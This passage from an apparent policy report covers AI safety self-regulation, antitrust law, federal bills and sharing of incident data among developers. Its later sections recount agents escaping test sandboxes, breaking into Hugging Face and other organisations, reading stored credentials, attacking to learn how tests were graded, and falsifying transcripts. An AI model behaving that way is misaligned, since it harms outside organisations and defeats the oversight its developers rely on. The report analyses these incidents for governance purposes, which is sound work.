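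Every American developer loses when a foreign competitor copies its models, so rivalry is a poor explanation for any failure to cooperate against copying. Schiff's office reports that Anthropic found about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Each developer sees only the activity on its own models, so a company that spread its accounts across several developers would be harder for any one to notice. The developers could compare suspicious accounts and network addresses without revealing how their models work.

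Still, the lawyers may have been right to be careful. Countering distillation could mean that competitors jointly refuse to serve the same customers, which looks like a boycott. In that case the companies need a change in the law, not just clearer guidance about it. Countering distillation also serves the companies' commercial interests unusually well, so the example tells us little about whether fear of antitrust law or fear of helping a rival stops a developer from sharing the results of a worrying safety test.

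The other evidence is less specific. In 2024 Anthropic told the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration that regulators should issue guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law permits. Clarity, it wrote, "would help determine whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". In the passages Felstead quotes, Anthropic names no project it had given up. Schnabel and Crane report that employees of leading developers often blame antitrust advice when they speak off the record. These employees are well placed to know, but blaming the law is also more comfortable than admitting they don't want to help a competitor. Schnabel and Crane acknowledge that competition and personal rivalries may play a part. Better evidence would be hard to find even if the problem were large, because legal advice is confidential and companies rarely announce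 projects they never started.

A good deal of cooperation has gone ahead anyway. All six members of the FMF (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have joined its agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities, according to *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026). In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested the safety of each other's models. They tested only models that were already public, which could reflect legal caution or a wish to protect trade secrets. These projects were all formal arrangements between large companies that can afford legal advice. If antitrust law is holding back cooperation, it would probably mainly affect quick, informal contacts between researchers and cooperation among smaller developers, where a missing project is hardest to notice.

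Companies that talk about slowing down have more reason to fear a lawsuit, because they already face one. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of their products. They want triple damages and an injunction. Stan reports that they relied on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. They cite Amodei's remark about needing a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, so asking for protection may help the plaintiffs in such a suit. The filing does not show that the companies broke the law, but it suggests that the example's 5% chance of a lawsuit is far too low for a slowdown. Six days after the filing, The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were still going ahead with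 SAFA.

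## The case for government rules and against an antitrust exemption

The four consumers suing over an alleged slowdown believe AI companies agreed to compete less. Some officials suspect an antitrust exemption would let the companies do so legally. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking exemptions so they can agree on limits to AI development. Other critics would object to a company-run body even in a highly competitive industry, because they don't trust any company to set the rules for dangers that fall mainly on the public.

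### Fear of market power

Regulation can be expensive for newcomers, and an exemption would let established companies make agreements with one another. A company might therefore ask for both to protect its position. But a sincere company might also ask for both if it expected legislation to take years and wanted to coordinate in the meantime, so outsiders can't infer a company's motive from the requests alone.

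Ferguson is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, the White House task force that has been pressing AI companies to adopt safety controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). So he seems to object to competitors setting limits together, not to safety measures in general.

The administration's charge of "moat-digging" is a blunter version of the same suspicion. Republicans in Congress are divided. Banks is sponsoring an exemption, while two other Republican senators criticised the idea on 15 September, according to Mark's *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (2026).

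One can oppose an exemption and still want rivals to talk about safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse but propose a way to structure safety talks until the federal government shows more leadership. Elsewhere, Stienon and Hanley argue that governments should use competition policy to stop established firms from monopolising new markets. An exemption may also be unnecessary. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of short essays, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to consider whether existing law can already recognise genuine safety cooperation.

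Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, describe AI as an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers. They argue that competition rules set in advance would probably work better than antitrust lawsuits brought after the harm is done, and they would have Congress add rules before removing any. If they are right about lawsuits, antitrust law is already a weak check on AI companies, and an exemption would weaken it further.

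The European Union's top antitrust enforcer goes further and says competition reduces AI risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Customers can leave a developer after a bad accident if it has competitors, and rivals have a reason to find and publicise flaws in one another's models. That argument is stronger for a chatbot that gives its users bad advice than for a model that helps someone attack a power station, because most victims of the attack would not be customers. Competition also causes the race that makes careful companies afraid to slow down. American enforcers have left some room for cooperation. Law360 adds that a top US official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

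### How a safety standard can burden smaller rivals

A safety standard can help the companies that write it even if every test in it is useful. Suppose testing costs each developer $10 million a year, whatever its size. A large developer with 100 million paying customers spends 10 cents per customer, while a small one with 1 million customers spends $10. If both made a profit of $15 per customer before the standard, the large developer now makes $14.90 and the small one makes $5.

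The large developer may profit from the standard. If its small rival raises prices by $10 to pay for the tests, the large developer can raise its own by $2 and still be cheaper relative to the rival than before. If it keeps its customers, it collects an extra $200 million a year and spends $10 million on testing. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. It can happen without a secret agreement or bad tests, as long as testing costs a small company as much as a large one.

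Delays can have a similar effect. During a 30-day wait before release, a large developer can keep selling its previous model, while a startup with a single product has nothing to sell and may be spending $5 million a month on staff and computers.

Open-model developers have more to fear, which helps explain why some people in the industry were worried about SAFA. Many of these developers give their models away, so they can't spread the cost of testing over paying customers. They might also find some rules impossible to follow, however much they spent. For example, a standard could require developers to watch for misuse or to withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous. OpenAI can do both with a model that runs on its own computers, but a developer that has published its model can't do either reliably, because other people are running copies on machines it doesn't control.

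Yet that loss of control is also a real safety problem, and a regulator with no commercial interest might write the same rule. Outsiders can't easily tell from the text of a standard whether its purpose is to prevent accidents or competition, so they have good reason to care who wrote it.

Government rules can favour large companies too. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner accuses Anthropic of wanting a "protective moat" of federal regulation. In August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others and agreed a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, but it kept the rules private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. A developer that hasn't seen the criteria can hardly prepare a model for review. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public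 Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the administration to publish the rules, partly so that Congress could use them in writing a law.

Legislators can reduce the burden on small companies by tying duties to size. The FRONTIER Act, one of the bills before Congress, has three tiers, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish transparency reports and report incidents.
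- A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also register, publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year.
- At $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it must also hire a licensed outside organisation to assess it continuously. Roughly five companies are this large.

Testing that costs $10 million a year would take up 3% of development spending for a company at the $1 billion threshold and 0.3% for one at the $10 billion threshold. Supporters quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, say lighter duties let smaller companies spend their time on technology instead of red tape. But a small company might also build a dangerous model, and it would then face the lightest duties.

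### Risks that companies impose on other people

In September Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said that self-regulation was not enough for AI. Stan reports that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, criticised self-regulation at a conference in Amsterdam at about the same time. On 22 September, two days before the SAFA plan became public, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI.

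The basic argument for government rules is that a developer can gain by releasing a model too early, however many competitors it has. Suppose a new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, almost all of it to people who never bought the model, so the expected damage is $100 million. Another month of testing would remove the danger but cost the developer $50 million in lost sales, so society would be better off if the developer waited. But the developer may expect to pay only a tenth of the damage, because it would go bankrupt first or because victims couldn't prove what had happened. Waiting would then save it an expected $10 million in damages and cost it $50 million in sales.

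A joint body can help a company that wants to be careful but is afraid its rivals won't be. The company in this example would rather release the model without waiting, even if every rival waited too and its lost sales fell to $20 million. Three companies in that position would have little reason to write a rule requiring the extra month. SAFA could therefore work exactly as its members wished and still leave the public with too much risk. Damage to the industry's reputation would push the members to take more care, but probably still not enough.

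On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, similarly asked Senate leaders for binding standards, along with mandatory independent audits. They argued that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models, and that when transparency is voluntary, companies disclose only what they choose to.

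### What is in force

Congress has not passed a comprehensive law on AI development. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that the Biden and Trump administrations relied mainly on executive orders and guidance, which can change with each election. Some state laws, such as California's SB 53, do bind developers.

The most important federal document is the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It sets up a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", according to a law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), and encourages developers to give the government access 30 days before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an earlier outline would have allowed 90 days,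 and that the final text expressly prohibits any requirement for a licence or advance approval. CAISI's voluntary testing agreements also gave the government no veto. When Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May, officials were not blocking any releases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, however, the government got two Anthropic models withdrawn. On the evening of 12 June the company's chief executive received a one-page letter from the commerce secretary. By midnight the company had switched off both models worldwide, three days after releasing them. Harmonious Discourse's *The Captured Exception*, a critical commentary, stresses that the government had held no hearing and obtained no court order. Officials can evidently act fast, but the country lacks a law that defines when they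 may do so and how a company can challenge them.

The accord of 29 September is voluntary too, but it now has dates. On 3 December the SI Force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs, agreed a schedule with the six companies that had signed: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan lists what each has promised:

| What each company promised | Due |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | End of December |
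| An outside auditor under contract | End of December |
| A public timetable for building technical safety controls | End of December |
| Basic company rules for those controls | End of January |
| A compliance review by independent directors (a goal, not a firm promise) | End of January |

Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that a company faces no penalty for missing a date. There is also no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet its December commitment just by signing a contract with an auditor. It could do so a month before it had any minimum standards to audit. Even so, the schedule covers Meta and Nvidia, which are not among SAFA's founders and whose chief executives had opposed the stronger draft order.

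### What the federal bills would do

The three main bills would all create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. They differ mainly in who does the testing and how much the government decides in advance.

| Bill | Who tests | How the government could stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
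| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary could block it | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | By refusing the approval needed for release | Senate bill from Schiff |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verifiers | The Commerce Department could step in if catastrophe were imminent (July version) | House bill, since revised |

The SAFE AI Act departs furthest from self-regulation. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of its three sponsors, said, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." Stockbrokers do partly police themselves through FINRA, but a federal agency oversees it. The Act would include civil penalties and emergency powers, according to her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The sponsors published a full discussion draft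 on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, but had not yet introduced it as a bill.

Under the draft, the evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally, and the models would have to meet government standards. Developers would also be liable when a model took unintended actions that harmed third parties. In the example above, a developer that expected to pay for all the damage would wait, though liability can't make a bankrupt company pay.

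The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer could increase its capabilities or the resources it puts into development. A company that slowed down under such an order wouldn't need an antitrust exemption, but it might have to wait a long time for the order. Most of the act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028.

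Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect make the administration's current approach official. Schiff also sponsors the antitrust exemption, so he evidently thinks companies can cooperate on safety and still need a government licence.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards. The July text names Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, as sponsor (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Under the July bill, an outside auditor would have certified that a company was following its own safety framework. For the largest developers, a licensed outside verifier would also have judged whether the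 framework was good enough to reduce catastrophic risk (Foundation for American Innovation, *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*).

*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, covers the July version of the bill and puts the maximum penalty for breaking the transparency and reporting rules at $1 million per violation per day. One violation lasting 30 days could therefore cost $30 million, or 0.6% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion. If a month's lead were worth more than that, the fine alone might not deter the company. But the bill would also require large developers to report catastrophic risks from models they used only internally, and SAFA could get that information only if its members chose to provide it.

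None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. The June House draft that preceded FRONTIER would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Dropping that provision may create a conflict with Trump. In *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House boasts of an order he signed in December 2025 to protect AI companies from the cost of complying with varying state laws.

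Support for federal testing may grow in the new Congress. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles in October that include a federal testing role. Hashim and colleagues write that Democrats will retake Congress in January, which could put her in line to chair the committee.

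### Can government do the job?

Supporters of a company-run body reply that the government has too few experts and moves too slowly. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock describe a "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than laws and regulators can adapt. Funding is also a problem. The June House draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. A company in FRONTIER's top tier spends at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, so CAISI's annual budget would be at most about 3% of what one such company spends in an average year.

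Testing a model costs much less than building it, so a regulator doesn't need to match a developer's budget. But it needs people who can understand the results, and they can earn more at the companies. Even OpenAI wants the government to have more of this expertise. Its June blueprint would make a stronger CAISI the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), though the blueprint would also have federal law replace state laws.

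The supporters can also point out that MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on private verifiers, so government and private testing differ less than the sponsors suggest in their speeches. The Foundation for American Innovation thinks such specialists would have more expertise and capacity than the government. But someone other than the tester can decide how much danger is acceptable. Under the June draft, the government would have made that decision, and a state or federal attorney general could have gone to court if a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. Under SAFA, the companies being tested would have a large say in what counted as safe enough.

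Private verifiers would also have a conflict of interest. Under FRONTIER, the largest developers would hire them, and a verifier that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. The Foundation for American Innovation counts competition among these specialists as an advantage. It may be one if the Commerce Department revokes the licences of verifiers that miss serious problems, but otherwise they might compete to be the most lenient.

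Finally, Congress could let the companies start SAFA now and put it under a federal agency later, much as Hassabis first proposed. The agency would inherit working tests and trained staff, which could shorten an 18-month wait. But legislators might treat a working SAFA as a reason not to act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, raised a similar worry about a draft bill, leaked in October, that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. He judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and feared that passing it would shut out stronger regulation. He also thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today.

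A later handover could also turn three companies' preferences into federal rules. Congress could guard against that by making the agency review every standard again before adopting it, with smaller and open-model developers free to object. The agency would also need its own power to demand data, or it would know only what SAFA's members had chosen to share.

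## What safety data the body would need and why companies hold it back

Like a regulator with the power to demand safety data, SAFA will have to decide what to ask for. Companies mind some requests much more than others. Sharing a warning about a weakness in widely used software does a company little harm, but describing how it trained its newest model could save a competitor months of work.

### Six kinds of safety data

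| Kind of data | What the body could do with it | What a rival could do with it | Main cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in a model or the software around it | Warn members that have the same weakness | Fix its own systems, or attack the owner's | Attackers may learn of a weakness before a fix exists |
| Misuse by users | Trace an offender who uses several companies' models | Learn who the owner's customers are and what they do | Breach of customers' privacy |
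| Dangerous-capability results | Judge whether a model needs stronger safeguards | See how advanced an unreleased model is | Loss of surprise, and pressure to delay the release |
| Incidents and near misses | Find causes that recur across companies | Avoid the same mistake, or mention it to the owner's customers | Lawsuits, investigations and bad publicity |
| Details of safeguards | Check whether they work | Copy them | Anyone who obtains the details can look for a way round them |
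| Training methods and compute (the computing power used) | Find out why a model misbehaves and what the next one may be able to do | Copy the methods and estimate costs and release dates | Loss of its most valuable trade secrets |

The same fact is often useful to both the body and a rival. Suppose an unreleased model solves 80% of a hacking test on which the best public model solves 50%. The body would want to check the model's safeguards before release, but a rival that saw the result would learn that its competitor is well ahead and might release its own model sooner.

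A near miss is an event that could easily have caused harm but didn't. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) recommends that companies handle near misses by voluntarily sharing information with each other. Under its scheme, formal incident reports go one way, from a company to an authority, after an event that meets a set definition. The Forum fears that a duty to report every odd event would discourage companies from raising early warnings.

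SAFA might find it hard to keep incident reporting separate from auditing, since it plans both to set rules for incident reports and to certify auditors. If a member can get into trouble with an auditor for a report it sends to warn other members, it will probably write the report later and with a lawyer's help.

### How the facts about Hugging Face came out

OpenAI had warnings more than six weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Around 26 May, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, one of its teams saw that an agent was exchanging messages with other agents and that some agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. After an outage on 4 July, the company found that agents had taken control of a piece of internal software. It fixed the problems it knew about,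 told the software's maker, JFrog, about a flaw on 6 July and resumed testing the next day. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into part of Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face, not OpenAI, noticed the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its records of the attack included the name of an OpenAI server.

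Hugging Face announced the attack in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI (2026) accepted responsibility five days later.

| Date (2026) | Who disclosed it | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent of unknown origin had broken in |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible, during a test of their hacking ability |
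| 28 July | Hugging Face | A detailed technical timeline of the attack |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The agents had also used four accounts on other services |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Its models had broken into three other organisations |
| 5 August | OpenAI | Its agents had compromised its own systems before they reached Hugging Face |
| 5 August | Meta | One of its models had broken into another company |
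| 26 August | OpenAI | Its staff had missed warnings in May and June |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research | About 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was graded |

Some of the later details followed public pressure. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reports that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist at a competing startup, asked for a detailed transcript. He wanted to know, among other things, whether the main agent knew its helpers were hacking. OpenAI had promised a technical report but gave no date.

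### What another developer needed to know

Other developers could do a lot with very little information. Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's admission. It looked at 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). None of the affected organisations it had reached by then had noticed anything. To start the search, Anthropic only needed to know that a model in a supposedly sealed test had reached the internet, which people at OpenAI had known eight weeks earlier. A warning in late May would have come too late for the April cases, but it might have prevented later ones.

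Anthropic's three incidents happened in test environments run by Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left those environments connected to the internet. Meta's model got out through the same vendor, and Irregular told Reuters that it was the "exact same" problem, according to CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. A developer could have checked for this problem without learning anything about a rival's models, as long as it knew which vendor and which setting to ask about.

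JFrog could warn its own customers too. Willison (2026) writes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog's release notes credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws. Any company that used the software could install the update, whether or not it belonged to a safety body.

A developer that wanted to prevent its own agents from behaving this way needed much more. OpenAI first said that the agents were looking for the answers to their test. Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), then read over a thousand transcripts. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents could already produce answers but feared that the grader would reject them, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the grading. A developer that relied on OpenAI's first account might have locked away its answer keys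 but kept giving its agents impossible tasks, which OpenAI later named as one of the causes.

Training was another likely cause. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had sometimes rewarded agents in training after they used methods it hadn't intended. A full explanation therefore requires the data in the bottom row of the first table, which companies guard most closely. OpenAI shared the general lesson but didn't publish the training data. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI also left out the instructions it had given the agents.

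A joint body also can't pass on a warning that its members haven't understood. OpenAI concedes in its report that in early July the leaders handling incidents did not grasp how much the agents' messages mattered. If SAFA had existed then and required members to report "incidents", OpenAI might have reported an outage in good faith.

### Why pooling test results helps

Serious failures can be too rare for one company to measure. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests to see whether a model breaks out of its environment, and it never does. The 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is still about 0.3%, because at any higher rate *p*, the chance of 1,000 tests in a row without a breakout, (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, is less than 5%.

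If five developers pool 1,000 clean tests each, the same calculation on all 5,000 gives a bound of about 0.06%. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

Pooling also makes it more likely that somebody sees a rare failure. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a company that runs 1,000 tests has a 37% chance of seeing no failures and concluding that there is no problem. For five such companies together, the chance of seeing none is less than 1%.

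The three incidents in Anthropic's review involved six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. A company with the same failure rate but only 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of seeing even one such run.

### When pooled figures mislead

The calculation assumes that every test has the same chance of failure and that one result doesn't affect another. Anthropic's six runs violate both assumptions. Four of them hit the same organisation, and all six took place in one vendor's faulty environment. If a rival added another 141,000 runs from a properly sealed environment, the pooled rate would fall by half without any model becoming safer.

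Pooled results can hide a problem with one model even when every developer runs the same tests. Suppose five developers each run 1,000 tests. Four have models that never fail, and the fifth has a model that fails 0.25% of the time. There is about an 8% chance that the fifth model passes all its tests, in which case the pool shows no failures and gives an upper bound of 0.06% on the failure rate. That bound is correct for the group, whose average rate is 0.05%, but the fifth model fails about four times as often as the bound suggests. Its developer could still publish the pooled figure as evidence that the model is safe.

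The set-up of a test can matter more than the model. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The difficulty of the tasks also matters. According to Forlini, 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board came from the hardest 22%. A developer that had removed the impossible tasks from its own copy of the test might have seen no trouble, and other developers would have learned little about the risk from its results.

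Companies also need to agree on what counts as an incident. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. According to the law firm O'Melveny, these include a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls. But KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running, so the state would apparently not count the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's cases could be three incidents or six, depending on whether one counts organisations or runs.

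Outside lists can instead overcount incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, appears to have listed Meta's case twice on the same day in its public monitor of AI incidents. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions changes to the other company's systems, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says that no damage occurred. Anyone counting entries would find two incidents of different severity.

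Even an accurate count of incidents can group different kinds of failure together. EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* (2026) warns against treating the summer's cases at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI as four instances of the same escape. OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw to escape, while Anthropic's models used a connection that had been left open. The first problem calls for stronger barriers and the second for checking the settings.

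The raw records may not be reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined. A body that relied on such records would need a second source, such as network logs, to check them against.

### Why companies hold data back

Trade secrets are the most obvious obstacle. American law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so lawyers are wary of sharing one even with people who promise to keep it. In December 2025 Musk's company xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to reveal information about their training data. The company argued that the data was valuable "precisely because" it was not public, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A joint body could accept confidential reports instead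 of the public disclosure that law requires. But secrets could still reach rivals, because SAFA's founders compete with one another and safety specialists often move between companies.

Companies also worry that regulators and plaintiffs will use their reports against them. On 4 August, a week after Hugging Face published its timeline, a group of state attorneys general, including Iowa's, cited Hugging Face's technical findings in a letter to OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Alabama issued a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and California sued OpenAI in November (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). Other companies will know about these actions when they decide whether to disclose similar findings in their own logs.

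OpenAI would probably have faced legal trouble even if it had said nothing, because Hugging Face had gone to the police and had the name of an OpenAI server in its records. Anthropic had a better chance of keeping quiet, since the victims it had reached had noticed nothing, but it published its findings six days after identifying the incidents. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company later disclosed that Claude had submitted real web forms and worked around websites' restrictions. Fear of lawsuits therefore doesn't always prevent disclosure. But Anthropic's first disclosure came when the whole industry was under scrutiny and a rival had just admitted something worse, which may have made disclosure less damaging than usual.

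Sharing can also weaken a company's position in court. OpenAI hired some outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers. That arrangement can allow a company to withhold an expert's findings from a plaintiff, but the company may lose this protection if it shares the findings with a third party such as SAFA.

Misuse reports raise another problem because they contain customers' account details and what they typed. European data protection law requires a legal basis for sharing this information. A company can also be sued over a partner's mistake. After a breach in November 2025 exposed users' names, email addresses and locations, a customer sued OpenAI and Mixpanel, an analytics company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025).

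Some data is dangerous whoever holds it. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may record correct answers to questions that nobody should be able to look up. If a government agency helped write the test, parts of it may be classified, and the body would need staff with security clearances. Ordinary attack logs are risky too, because they can contain working passwords. When Hugging Face tried to analyse its attack logs with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests. It used an open model on its own computers instead, which also kept the attacker's data and the credentials inside the company.

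A joint body that collected all this would attract attackers. If it held details of every member's unfixed weaknesses, one successful attack would expose them all. AI developers have struggled to protect their own secrets. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets inside the company, including credentials for a cybersecurity monitoring tool.

Even a company with no legal or security worries has a reason to take data without giving any, because sharing can be a prisoner's dilemma too. Suppose each of five members has one incident to report. A member that reports loses 2 units in staff time and embarrassment, and each of the other four gains 1 unit from reading the report. If everyone reports, each member gains 2 units overall, but a member that withholds its report while the others share theirs gains 4.

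The body could withhold reports from members that don't contribute their own. But a member could send in trivial reports to keep its access, and a careful company might have nothing to report. The body can't tell whether a company that reports nothing is safe or secretive without looking at that company's records.

### Ways to share with less exposure

A common reporting format is the easiest improvement. Each report would state which model a company tested, what the model was asked to do, which tools and safeguards were active, how many times the test ran and what counted as a failure. METR says an investigation should also establish whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether copies of the model colluded and whether training had reinforced the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

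Fully investigating an incident can take weeks or months. The Frontier Model Forum warns that reports will be unreliable if deadlines assume a company already knows the cause. The body could ask for a short notice within days and a full report later. The first notice of the Hugging Face incident might have needed only two sentences.

A format can't make different tests equivalent. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests* reports that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each used its own tests. To compare the results properly, they would have had to run the same tests under the same conditions. A format also doesn't make anyone fill it in. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) reports that Hugging Face called for companies to be required to disclose records of what their agents did. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) published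 a letter about Meta's incident that asked for federal disclosure obligations.

Companies that won't show data to a rival may show it to a trusted intermediary, a neutral organisation that passes on only what they have agreed to share. Members would send it full reports under a confidentiality agreement. Its staff would look for common causes, remove whatever the other members didn't need and send out a warning. In the Irregular case, an intermediary could have told every developer to check its settings with that vendor, without naming Anthropic or Meta.

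The outside investigation of OpenAI came close to this. Two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist worked unpaid at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They found errors in OpenAI's first account of the agents' motives. But OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the basic terms of the work, and the investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's planned fixes. The researchers said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. An intermediary that judged members as well as helping them learn would need the right to choose its own questions. Companies outside SAFA might not consider it neutral enough for that job, because three of their competitors would run it.

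Removing names gives less protection in a small group. If SAFA has three members and circulates an anonymous report from one of them, each recipient can rule itself out, which leaves two candidates. Details such as the size of the test or the type of model may then reveal which one wrote it. A few unusual requests can also identify a customer whose name has been removed. European law still treats such records as personal data if the holder can reasonably connect them to someone.

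Publishing only totals, or delaying publication, gives companies more protection. California's SB 53 does both. Developers must report a critical incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary with anonymised, aggregated information, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Older, aggregated data also tends to carry less antitrust risk than recent, detailed data. But a yearly summary would have been little use to Anthropic in July, when it started its search two days after OpenAI's announcement.

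The body could set different delays for different data. It could warn affected companies about a vulnerability at once but hold back a capability result until the model was on sale, when rivals could test it themselves. That delay wouldn't work for a model its developer used only internally, like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

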